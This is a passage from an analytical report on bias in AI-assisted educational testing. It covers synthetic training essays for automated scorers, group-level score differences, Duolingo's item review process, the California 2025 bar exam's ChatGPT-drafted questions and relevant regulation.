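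PERSUADE's human raters agreed with each other at only about 0.75, so the near-perfect agreement of the mixed scorers is not evidence of good scoring. A scorer that reaches 0.95 on GPT-4 essays has probably learned to recognize what GPT-4 writes when asked for a 2-point essay, which a human rater might not score as a 2.

Newer models also have trouble writing to a requested score. In *SWIM*, Do, Kontak and Sachan (2026) gave models target scores for several criteria and checked the resulting essays with a scorer trained on student essays. Even with rubric descriptions and sample essays, GPT-5.4 reached an average QWK of at best 0.42 between requested and predicted scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.58. Some of the mismatch may come from the scorer, since model-written essays differ from the student essays it was trained on.

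Low-scoring essays were the hardest to imitate. Real ones had 0.65 capitalisation errors per 100 words, while Claude's imitations had 12.57, and their sentences were much simpler. In contrast, the smaller models that Do and colleagues trained on student essays produced realistic sentence structures but almost no grammar mistakes.

These imitations could be a problem for second-language writers. The instructions in the study by Zhang and colleagues paired frequent language errors with weak thinking at low scores, and rare errors with outstanding thinking at the top score. A student who argues well in faulty English fits neither description. If the generator follows the instructions closely, the scorer may learn to treat language errors as a sign of poor reasoning. The ETS studies reported results by race but not for English learners, so they cannot show whether this happened.

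### Scoring the synthetic answers again

Some researchers have a model score the synthetic answers after they are written instead of relying on the requested score. In *Semantic Grading of Written Answers in Low-Resource Language Bangla* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash writes answers of varying quality and Gemini 2.5 Flash scores them. *Concept-based Rubrics Improve LLM Formative Assessment and Data Synthesis* (2025) describes a small scorer trained entirely on synthetic answers that a model generated and then rescored.

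A second scoring by a model judge can identify essays that missed their target, but it also introduces the judge's own severity and biases. The ETS procedure avoids this because GPT-4o writes the essays but never scores them. Having people score a sample of the synthetic essays would be safer, as Zhang and colleagues recommend for future work.

### Less over-scoring of Asian and Pacific Islander students

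Zhang and colleagues also compared average human and machine scores for each racial group, after putting both sets of scores on a common scale. Scorers trained only on student essays tended to give Asian and Pacific Islander students higher scores than human raters did. On a task about driverless cars, the difference was more than 0.2 standard deviations, compared with a usual limit of 0.1. Adding synthetic essays from either model reduced it to around 0.1, and large differences for this group shrank on all seven tasks.

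Each test set contained only 15 to 43 of these students. If human and machine scores have a correlation of 0.8, chance typically moves the average difference for 30 students by about 0.12, so the result for any one task is weak evidence. Differences in the same direction on seven tasks are more convincing.

To find a cause, the researchers estimated which words most influenced each scorer. On the driverless-car task, the scorer trained only on student essays gave a 3 to an essay that a human rater had scored 1, apparently because it contained "driverless" and "car". "Driverless" was also among the most influential words in essays by Asian and Pacific Islander students, along with connecting words such as "cause" and "so". When the training data included synthetic essays, the influential words were more similar across groups.

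One possible explanation is that synthetic essays use the task's vocabulary at every score level, so those words no longer separate good essays from bad ones. Zhang and colleagues warn that a list of influential words cannot establish this, because an essay's meaning depends on more than individual words.

### Guessing the writer's race

The second study tested whether a model could write essays in the style of a particular racial group. In *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, Badola, Zhang and Li (2026) again showed GPT-4 and GPT-4o five student essays with the same score, but this time all five writers belonged to one group. The model had to guess the group and then write new essays in the same style. Each of the five racial groups appeared in the same number of requests.

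GPT-4 most often guessed Asian and GPT-4o most often guessed White, whichever group had written the samples. The guess was right for 33% of GPT-4's essays and 34% of GPT-4o's. Random guessing would be right about 20% of the time, so the guesses reflected some information about the writers, but each model's general tendency to guess certain groups had a large effect. For students in the "other" category, which includes Native American and multiracial students, GPT-4 was right for 6 of 860 essays.

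Badola and colleagues then trained one scorer on student essays alone and four on mixtures. They sorted the synthetic essays by generator and by whether the guess was right, and left out all those based on White students' essays. They tested every scorer on the same 2,000 student essays:

| Synthetic essays added | Number added | QWK | Overall SMD | SMD for White students | Range of SMDs across groups |
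|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.826 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 to 0.17 |
| GPT-4, right guesses | about 1,250 | 0.826 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.05 |
| GPT-4, wrong guesses | about 2,760 | 0.829 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.02 |
| GPT-4o, right guesses | about 1,180 | 0.825 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.09 |
| GPT-4o, wrong guesses | about 3,030 | 0.833 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.06 |

The student-only scorer was too generous to every group, and all four mixtures brought its scores closer to the human average. Agreement hardly changed.

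### What the wrong guesses imply

Synthetic essays based on a wrong guess helped about as much as those based on a correct one, which suggests that capturing how each group writes was not why the essays helped. The comparison is not entirely fair, because there were more than twice as many essays with wrong guesses. Those essays may also have had the right style, since the model had still seen five real essays from the correct group.

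The synthetic essays evidently lowered scores in general. The better evidence for this is the scores of White students, whose SMD fell from 0.14 to between −0.01 and 0.08 even though none of the added essays imitated them.

They did not narrow the differences between groups either. The gap between the SMDs of the most and least over-scored groups was 0.03 before the change and 0.03 to 0.07 afterwards, depending on the mixture. Badola and colleagues call the improvement bias mitigation, but it looks much more like a correction of general leniency. A developer could have achieved something similar by subtracting a constant from every score.

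Badola and colleagues do not know why the scores fell. Perhaps a synthetic essay written to deserve a 3 is more polished than a student's 3, so a scorer trained on synthetic essays gives the student's essay too low a score. This would fit a result from Do and colleagues, who found that an open model without special training wrote mostly strong essays even when they requested a realistic range.

The researchers chose the best version of each scorer using the same 2,000 essays on which they reported the results, so all the scorers look somewhat better than they are. The largest gain in QWK, from 0.826 to 0.833, is small enough that another training run might not repeat it.

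### An error in the opposite direction

Zero-shot GPT-4o made the opposite error on PERSUADE essays, under-scoring Asian American students more than other groups. A model's biases as a scorer therefore do not predict those of a small scorer trained on human scores.

The opposite directions also limit what the ETS results can show about fairness. Synthetic essays lowered scores that had been too high, so the new scores were fairer. If a scorer had started out too harsh on a group, the same reduction would have made its scores for that group less fair. A developer has to measure the direction of the error for each group before adding synthetic essays and check again afterwards.

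### Synthetic answers for a group that is scored too low

*BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that synthetic answers can help an under-scored group. The study used short answers to five items from California's state science test, where human raters score each answer 0, 1 or 2. Top-scoring answers by English learners made up less than 1% of the total, so errors on them had very little weight in training.

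The researchers trained automated scorers on about 1,400 answers per item to imitate a small testing programme. Human raters already gave English learners the top score less often than other students. The automated scorers widened this gap by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, depending on the item.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the scientific content of a top-scored answer by another student in the style of an English learner. A second model removed rewrites that looked artificial, and the researchers added 20 of the remaining rewrites to the training answers. The widening fell from 1.4 percentage points to 0.5 on one item, disappeared on another, and rose from 1.6 to 1.7 on a third. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

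Having GPT-4o only paraphrase the few top-scored answers by English learners worked less well than the main method. On the item where the main method failed, paraphrasing widened the gap by 2.2 points, which was more than the main method did. Paraphrases add little variety, and GPT-4o may also remove the learners' phrasing that the scorer needs in its training data.

The labels in this method are probably more reliable than the scores a model is asked to write to. A human rater had already given the original answer a 2, and the rewrite still deserves a 2 if the science is unchanged. This works for science because the rubric concerns content, but it would be harder to justify for an English essay, where changing the language can change the score the essay deserves.

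*Using GPT-4 to Augment Unbalanced Data for Automatic Scoring* (2023) describes an earlier, related method in which GPT-4 wrote extra science answers at score levels that few students had received.

### Scorers trained only on synthetic answers

In the ETS studies, human scores remained in the mixture and could partly correct bad labels. Nguyen (2026), in *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring*, removed this protection by training some scorers on synthetic essays alone. The essays imitated three collections of writing by English learners. For one version, Nguyen trained the generator on student essays with each language error marked, so that it would make more realistic mistakes. These are the QWKs on real essays:

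| Collection | Trained on student essays | Trained on ordinary synthetic essays | Trained on synthetic essays with realistic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge First Certificate | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Write & Improve | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| ELLIPSE | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Realistic errors made a large difference on one collection and little on the other two. The generator had learned from real scored essays, even in the tests with as few as 50 synthetic ones, so this method still requires human scores. Nguyen did not compare groups of students.

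A scorer can also look better than it is if developers test it on synthetic answers. In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' *Simulation as Reality?* (2025), a small model trained only on synthetic answers to science questions did very well on answers from simulated students and worse on answers from real ones. It still outperformed GPT-4o on most types of question. The test involved only 60 university students, and the model ranked answers instead of scoring them.

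Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, found a similar gap when language models did the scoring. Experts scored 224 mathematics answers by high-school students and 224 by language models imitating students. Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two points on 29% of the real answers but only 13% of the synthetic ones. The synthetic mistakes were more alike, which may have made them easier to judge. A developer should use real student answers for a scoring system's final test, even if it was trained mostly on synthetic ones.

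### When researchers plant a bias

The ETS researchers did not ask for biased essays, so the lack of obvious harm in their studies does not show that biased essays would be harmless. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly by training Llama 3.1 on real biographies mixed with synthetic ones containing deliberate gender bias of various kinds. The synthetic biographies made up between 5% and 50% of the total.

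When the model then identified people's professions from their biographies, its accuracy rose for men and fell for women. The biased text also raised the salaries the model recommended for both sexes, but more for men. Bias in synthetic text can therefore pass into a model's later judgements, even when the model also learns from real text.

Llama 3.1 is a general language model that learned from text it had written itself. A small essay scorer learns only one task, so it might pick up less of the bias or more. The research organisation AIR is studying whether AI-generated answers to tests and surveys reproduce measurement bias between groups, but it has not yet reported results.

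### The Electoral College task

One of the seven writing tasks in both ETS studies is political. Students write to their state senator and argue either for keeping the Electoral College, the system of state electors that chooses the US president, or for replacing it with a national popular vote. Neither study compared the scores of essays on the two sides.

A model that writes training essays might not argue each side of an issue equally often. *IssueBench* (2025) tests which positions models take when they help users write about political issues. It found that models could be steered to any position on most issues, but that strong default positions were harder to overcome.

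In an invented example, a developer asks for 100 essays worth a 5 and 100 worth a 3, and lets the model choose the side:

| Requested score | For a popular vote | For the Electoral College |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 |

A scorer that judged quality perfectly would not need to know the writer's position. Real scorers rely on imperfect signs of quality, such as whether an essay quotes the source texts. For example, on both sides of the issue, 80% of essays with a score of 5 might quote them, compared with 20% of essays with a score of 3.

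Among the essays that quote the sources, those for a popular vote have an average score of 4.78 (64 have a 5 and 8 have a 3), and those against it have an average of 4.14 (16 have a 5 and 12 have a 3). Training pushes the scorer to predict these averages because doing so minimises the squared error. Two students who quote the sources equally well then get scores about 0.6 points apart because of their opinions.

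Adding 200 student essays with human scores, 50 for each combination of score and position, reduces the gap to about 0.3 points. The overall SMD may not show the problem.

Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by requesting one essay for and one against in each round, at every score level. In the example, 50 essays for each combination of score and position would eliminate the gap.

A scorer trained on equal numbers of essays for each side can still be biased if the model writes one side better. Suppose the model's essays for a popular vote are more convincing than its essays for the Electoral College, but both are labeled 5. The scorer then learns that an essay for a popular vote has to be better to earn a 5. Students who argue for a popular vote would get lower scores than students who argue equally well for the Electoral College.

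The paired-essay test described earlier could detect either error. A developer would score the same pairs with a scorer trained only on student essays and one trained on both student and synthetic essays, training each several times to allow for chance. If the viewpoint gap is consistently larger with the second scorer, the synthetic essays are the cause, because the training differs in no other way.

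## Reviewing AI-written items and automated scores before use

Organisations that use AI to write or score tests usually have people check its work before using it. Duolingo has described such a process in detail for its English test, which people mostly take to apply to universities. A similar process for California's bar exam in February 2025 let many faulty questions through.

### How Duolingo checks a generated question

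*Responsible AI for Test Equity and Quality* (Burstein, LaFlair and colleagues, 2024) follows a reading task from design to use. The task includes filling in missing words in a passage and choosing its main idea and a title. Most of the paper's authors work for Duolingo.

| Stage | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Define the reading skills and specify the task | Assessment specialists |
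| Instructions | Write the prompts for GPT-4 | Machine-learning and assessment researchers |
| Generation and filtering | GPT-4 writes passages and questions, and a program drops unsuitable ones | The program, by preset rules |
| Fairness review | Look for factual errors and for upsetting or culturally inaccessible content | Trained reviewers |
| Quality review | Check that the item tests the intended skill | Trained reviewers |
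| Statistical check | Look for differential item functioning (DIF) | The statistics flag an item, and fairness reviewers reread it |

Duolingo also uses the reviewers' comments to improve the prompts, the filters and the review guidelines.

The filters in the published examples reject questions that fit the passage poorly or have answers of extreme length. The question about Taylor Swift's tour would probably pass because it is short and makes sense, so fairness review is the first stage likely to catch it.

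None of these stages includes a trial with test takers before launch. If the answers for the DIF analysis come from live tests, an unfair item may already have lowered someone's score.

Sending flagged items back to fairness review can also fail. Reviewers may have approved an item the first time because nothing in it looked unfair, and a statistical flag does not show what the problem is. In the study by Church, Belzak and colleagues that Duolingo summarised, reviewers had particular trouble recognising gaps between nationalities. Removing every item with a large unexplained gap would be safer than a second review alone.

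### What acceptance rates leave out

Burstein and colleagues explain the process but do not measure how many unfair items it catches. The closest published figures are acceptance rates. Lorié and Dadey cite two studies of the Duolingo test, in which experts kept 454 of 789 generated reading passages (58%) and 725 of 900 listening tasks (81%).

These figures show that the reviewers reject a lot of material. But the figures include rejections for any reason and do not measure the faults that remain in accepted items. Reviewers could reject four passages in ten for being dull or confusing and still miss every question that depends on American pop culture.

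A testing organisation could measure how many faulty items its reviewers catch by mixing items with known faults into a normal batch. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted items, their detection rate is 60%. With so few items, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, so the organisation would need to repeat the exercise. It should also count knowledge problems separately from upsetting content, since automatic filters were much worse at detecting knowledge problems.

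### Checking the scorer

Duolingo's writing task gives test takers five minutes to respond to a question. Trained raters score a sample of responses from 1 to 6 for content, coherence, vocabulary and grammar, and these ratings are used to train an automated scorer. The sample has roughly equal numbers of men and women from seven first-language groups: Arabic, Mandarin, Telugu, English, Spanish, Gujarati and Bengali.

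Duolingo then checks the scorer for differential rater functioning, the equivalent of DIF for scorers, by comparing the scores that different groups receive for responses of the same quality. If Arabic speakers get lower machine scores than Spanish speakers for equally good responses, the scorer may be biased.

It also breaks each score into parts. In an invented example, a response might start from an average score of 3.5, gain 0.4 for content, 0.1 for coherence and 0.2 for vocabulary, and lose 0.6 for grammar, for a total of 3.6. A developer can then see whether a group's lower scores come from grammar, which the test is supposed to measure, or from something harder to justify.

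This is a good design, but it has two limits. If human ratings define "equal quality", the analysis cannot detect a bias that the raters share. It also covers only the seven most common languages among test takers, so smaller groups need a separate check. The seven do not include Japanese or Korean, whose speakers got some of the lowest scores for their bands in Gayed's TOEFL study.

Before Duolingo introduces a new scorer, staff write up the evidence that it is accurate and fair. Several experts, including the company's senior assessment and AI researchers, have to approve it. Weekly reports then track whether scores or the mix of test takers are changing.

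### The California bar exam

California's bar exam for prospective lawyers includes 200 multiple-choice questions. For February 2025, the State Bar needed new ones because its usual supplier did not allow remote testing. The State Bar's *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score* lists where they came from. The test-preparation company Kaplan wrote 117, and 54 came from a bank of questions for first-year law students. ACS Ventures, a company the State Bar had hired for statistical work, drafted the other 29 with ChatGPT.

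ACS edited the structure of its questions but left the checks for accuracy, bias and suitability for new lawyers to panels of recently licensed lawyers, lawyers who supervise them and law school staff. The panels did not know which questions came from ChatGPT.

California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026) reports how the questions performed. Combining its figures with the State Bar's gives this comparison:

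| | Drafted with ChatGPT | Kaplan | First-year exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 29 | 117 | 54 |
| Any statistical problem | 45% | 16% | 15% |
| Negative discrimination | 21% | 8% | 4% |
| Removed from scoring | 21% | 15% | 11% |

In test statistics, discrimination measures whether people who do well on the whole exam tend to get a particular question right. It is negative when weaker test takers do better on the question than stronger ones. On one criminal law question drafted with ChatGPT, 34% chose the official answer and 50% chose another, and those who chose the official answer tended to have lower overall scores. Such a result can mean that the answer key is wrong or that the question has two defensible answers.

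The comparison isn't a fair test of AI drafting. Kaplan's lawyers edited their questions through several rounds before the panels saw them, while nobody at ACS reviewed the legal content. Almost half of the ChatGPT questions were on criminal law, so the subject may also have affected the results. But 11 of the 29 had already done well in a trial in November 2024, which should have helped. Lightly edited ChatGPT questions did badly here, but this doesn't show that AI drafts always will.

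### How the reviewers missed the problems

The State Bar left 29 of the 200 questions out of the scores, coincidentally the same number that ChatGPT had drafted. The panels had found problems in 17 (59%) of the excluded questions. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the other 171 questions they also criticised. Some of the criticised questions may have gone through repairs that fixed one fault and left another.

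The next reviewer was a single legal expert who edited questions in all seven subjects, whereas the usual supplier employs two specialists for each subject. Of the 29 questions later removed, the expert had edited 25 and approved every one.

At least one expert reviewed every question for legal accuracy before the exam, as the State Bar told the court, but the review of some questions came too late to correct them. According to the California State Auditor, 23 questions skipped the expert's editing stage because they had done well in the November trial and the State Bar wanted to keep them unchanged. The expert checked all 200 questions twelve days before the exam. Sixty needed small corrections and six more had possible legal errors, but the State Bar had already printed and uploaded the questions, so it could only drop the six from the scores afterwards.

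Two of those six were among the questions that had done well in November. A question can separate strong students from weak ones and still be legally wrong, for example if most strong students learned the same outdated rule. An expert therefore still needs to review questions that have good statistics.

The accounts of the final style check also conflict. The auditor lists a grammar and style check by State Bar staff. But Axios' *California bar exam's AI scandal sets stage for high-stakes retake* (2025), citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that the director of the State Bar admitted it had not copy-edited the questions. The director learned of some typos from Reddit.

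ACS drafted questions, ran the panels that reviewed them, analysed the results and advised on which questions to remove. Even if it did each job honestly, it had a reason to judge its own questions favourably. The auditor recommends separating these roles. The State Bar of California (2026) accepted all the auditor's recommendations. It disagreed with some findings but did not say which ones because of a lawsuit. The committee responsible for the exam has also approved a plan for 21 experts, three for each subject.

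The exam became notorious mainly because its testing software crashed repeatedly, not because of the AI questions. The State Bar adjusted the scoring because of the technical and administrative problems, raising the pass rate from about 36% to 65%. The statistics above measure difficulty, discrimination and whether people chose the wrong options. They do not measure bias between groups, so a question could pass all three checks and still put one group at a disadvantage.

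### Why a trial still matters

Only 35 of the 200 bar exam questions had been through a trial run. The American Institutes for Research (AIR), by contrast, tried out its generated items on about 700 people. In *Using Generative AI for Item Development*, Cheban-Gore, Belwalkar and Curnow had ChatGPT write 45 items for each of three traits or abilities, giving it careful definitions, a target population and advice on writing good items.

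Some of the items were still redundant, and others had statistical problems that appeared only in the trial. The researchers conclude that both human review and testing are necessary. The items were apparently rating-scale statements rather than exam questions with right answers, so the results give little indication of how often an exam question would fail.

Lorié and Dadey report in their guidance for US states that AI can help predict how difficult or biased an item will be, but not accurately enough to replace students' answers. They also found no agreed best method for generating or evaluating items, beyond involving people throughout.

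### Human and model reviewers

Having a second model review the items would be cheaper than paying people. In *STAIR-AIG*, Kim, Li and colleagues (2025) compared one human expert's reviews of 24 AI-written critical-thinking items with those of four OpenAI models. Each reviewer rated every part of an item as unacceptable (1), in need of revision (2) or satisfactory (3).

| | Human expert | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o3-mini |
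|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overall rating of 18 multiple-choice items | 2.22 | 2.61 | 2.56 | 2.28 | 2.82 |
| Unacceptable passages in 6 fill-in-the-blank items | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unacceptable options among 180 in multiple-choice items | 4 | 3 | 28 | 15 | 0 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the models were too lenient, which is true of the overall ratings and especially of the passages. But GPT-4o rejected seven times as many multiple-choice options as the expert did. The study had only one human reviewer, so it cannot show whether the models or the expert were right when they disagreed.

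The expert's comments are more relevant to bias. The expert criticised one item as culturally or ethically biased and another as one-sidedly positive about its subject. According to Kim and colleagues, the models often missed such problems.

The instructions may partly explain this. They included a general requirement to ensure fairness, but the published criteria cover relevance, clarity and the quality of the options, not culture. In the ETS study, GPT-4 also missed most unfair texts until it had a list of topics to avoid. But the human expert noticed the cultural problems with nearly the same instructions.

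Lorié and Dadey cite two studies that compared AI reviews of exam questions with human verdicts. In one, a small Llama 3 model accepted 18% of the reading items that people had judged bad. In the other, a group of models accepted 17% of the medical licensing questions that clinicians had found faulty. At these rates, if 30 of 100 drafts were faulty, about five would get through. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but even a few faulty questions can change who passes an exam.

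### What the reviewers never see

Models and statistical programs can also affect the review by selecting which items reach it. Brooks (2026) tested this in *What Reaches Expert Review?* with 32,000 AI-written statements for personality questionnaires. The statements covered five traits, each with four attributes, such as curiosity for openness.

A program converted each statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compared the embeddings, removed statements that seemed redundant or unstable, and assembled a 40-item form for experts to review. Brooks kept the original statements but changed the model that produced the embeddings.

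Forms built from the same statements but with different embedding models shared a median of only 6 of their 40 items. This is close to the overlap expected by chance. If each form draws on 400 statements, 20 for each attribute, and two per attribute are picked at random, two forms would share an average of 4 items.

Every form that Brooks could evaluate still covered all 20 attributes, so an expert reading one would have no reason to suspect a problem. Earlier in the screening, some attributes disappeared even though a statistical measure of the item set improved. The culturally responsive biology exam had a similar gap, with no questions on alleles.

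The low overlap may be harmless if the discarded statements were just as good. Brooks used no human reviewers or test takers, so the study cannot show whether any of the forms was better or fairer. Personality statements are also more interchangeable than exam questions. But when the choice of items depends this much on a technical setting, someone should check what the program rejects. A testing organisation could give reviewers a random sample of rejected items, without saying which were rejected, and see whether the filter removes some topics or groups more often than others.

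### Reviewers with the same blind spot

Adding reviewers helps less if they all miss the same things. Suppose a model has written 100 slanted source texts about strikes, 50 favouring the owners and 50 favouring the workers. A reviewer who sympathises with the workers notices 90% of the texts that favour the owners but only 30% of those that favour the workers. A reviewer who sympathises with the owners does the reverse. Each reviewer catches 60% of the texts overall.

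If one objection is enough to stop a text, and reviewers of the same kind make their mistakes independently, these are the average numbers that get through:

| Panel | Texts favouring the owners | Texts favouring the workers | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two who sympathise with the workers | 0.5 | 24.5 | 25 |
| Three who sympathise with the workers | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| One of each | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 |

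Two reviewers with different views miss far fewer biased texts than three who share the same view. The advantage depends on how the panel makes decisions. Under majority vote, a lone dissenter always loses, so a single reasoned objection should lead to a discussion or a rewrite.

The same applies to history. An item about a border dispute needs reviewers who are historians and know the accounts taught on both sides, ideally including some from each country. They should look for wording or an answer key that would wrongly penalise a well-informed student, which they can do without accepting each other's conclusions. Where the evidence is settled, as with the radiation at Kyshtym, the panel should follow it and not look for someone to deny it.

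California chose its 17 panel members mainly through professional contacts and from lists of recently licensed lawyers. It had no written criteria for their qualifications. People recruited through the same networks may well share assumptions, although the auditor did not test whether these reviewers did.

### Deferring to the model

A reviewer may also accept a doubtful item because a model has already approved it. Lorié and Dadey argue that this risk grows as people depend more on the AI. An experienced item writer who asks a model for ideas can easily reject a bad one, but a teacher who receives a recommendation without knowing how the system produced it has little basis for disagreeing.

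Kim and colleagues kept the expert's review separate from the models' reviews, so their study can't show whether seeing the models' high ratings would have made the expert more lenient. A testing organisation could test for this effect by giving half of its reviewers the items alone and the other half the same items with a favourable model rating. If the second group rejects fewer faulty items, the ratings are influencing them.

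The simplest precaution, for essay scores as well as exam items, is to have people record their own verdict before they see the model's. If a teacher sees that the model gave an essay a 3 and then decides whether a 3 is reasonable, the second opinion is not independent.

Hiding the source of each question, as California did, prevents reviewers from trusting or distrusting a question because AI wrote it. But Burstein and colleagues point out that reviewers of AI-written text need to look for problems such as invented facts. An organisation can hide the sources and still have reviewers look for these problems by telling them that any question may come from a model. Reviewers also need enough time to disagree. California's expert had eight batches to edit in a few months, and the final corrections came too late to use.

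### What the rules require

Under the main US testing standards, published by three professional organisations in 2014, test developers who rely on experts should document the experts' qualifications and how they were chosen. These standards are not laws. Since November 2025, the State Bar of California has required board approval for any use of AI to draft bar exam questions. In 2024, staff had decided to use AI for this without telling the director or the board.

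Lorié and Dadey advise US states to use automated scoring systems that always give the same response the same score, that developers have checked against human ratings, and that run in a secure environment. The first requirement removes random variation but not bias, because such a system can still take a point off every essay by a second-language writer.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Developers of these systems must examine their training data for possible biases and make human oversight possible. The Act also requires that the people overseeing a system can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. An essay scorer clearly counts as high-risk, but a model that only drafts questions for people to review is a less obvious case. These duties were originally set to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the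 European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so developers should confirm which date applies.

Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, said in 2024 that using AI as the only marker of students' work does not comply with its rules. A person must therefore be involved, but that person may not notice a bias or feel free to overrule the AI.

### Which check can find which bias

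| Type of bias | Check that can detect it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype in an item | Fairness review that includes people from the group concerned | Stereotypes that all the reviewers accept |
| Unequal background knowledge | Review by people from the test takers' countries, then DIF analysis | Gaps in small groups, or a bias running through the whole test |
| One-sided answer key | Experts with differing views, and a check for negative discrimination | An account that all the experts and strong students learned |
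| Omission in a source text | An expert's list of what the text should include | Anything missing from the list |
| Narrow or slanted choice of topics | A count of topics across the whole test, including rejected items | Slant within a topic |
| Unequal treatment of countries | Swapping the countries in an invented case | Wording that is equally misleading about both |
| Political bias in scoring | Equally good essays with opposite conclusions | Bias on topics not tested |
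| Reaction to a student's name or group | Scoring the same essay with and without the label | Clues in the essay itself |
| Penalty for dialect or second-language writing | Versions of one answer that differ only in language, with separate scores for each criterion | Bias that the human raters share |
| Severity | Comparing average scores with human scores, overall and by group | Errors that cancel out within a group |
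| Halo effect | Changing one quality of an essay and checking the scores for the others | Halo from qualities not changed |
| Change after a model update | Rescoring saved essays with the new version | Small changes, if there are few essays |
| Bias learned from synthetic essays | Comparing scorers trained with and without them | Bias already present in the student data |
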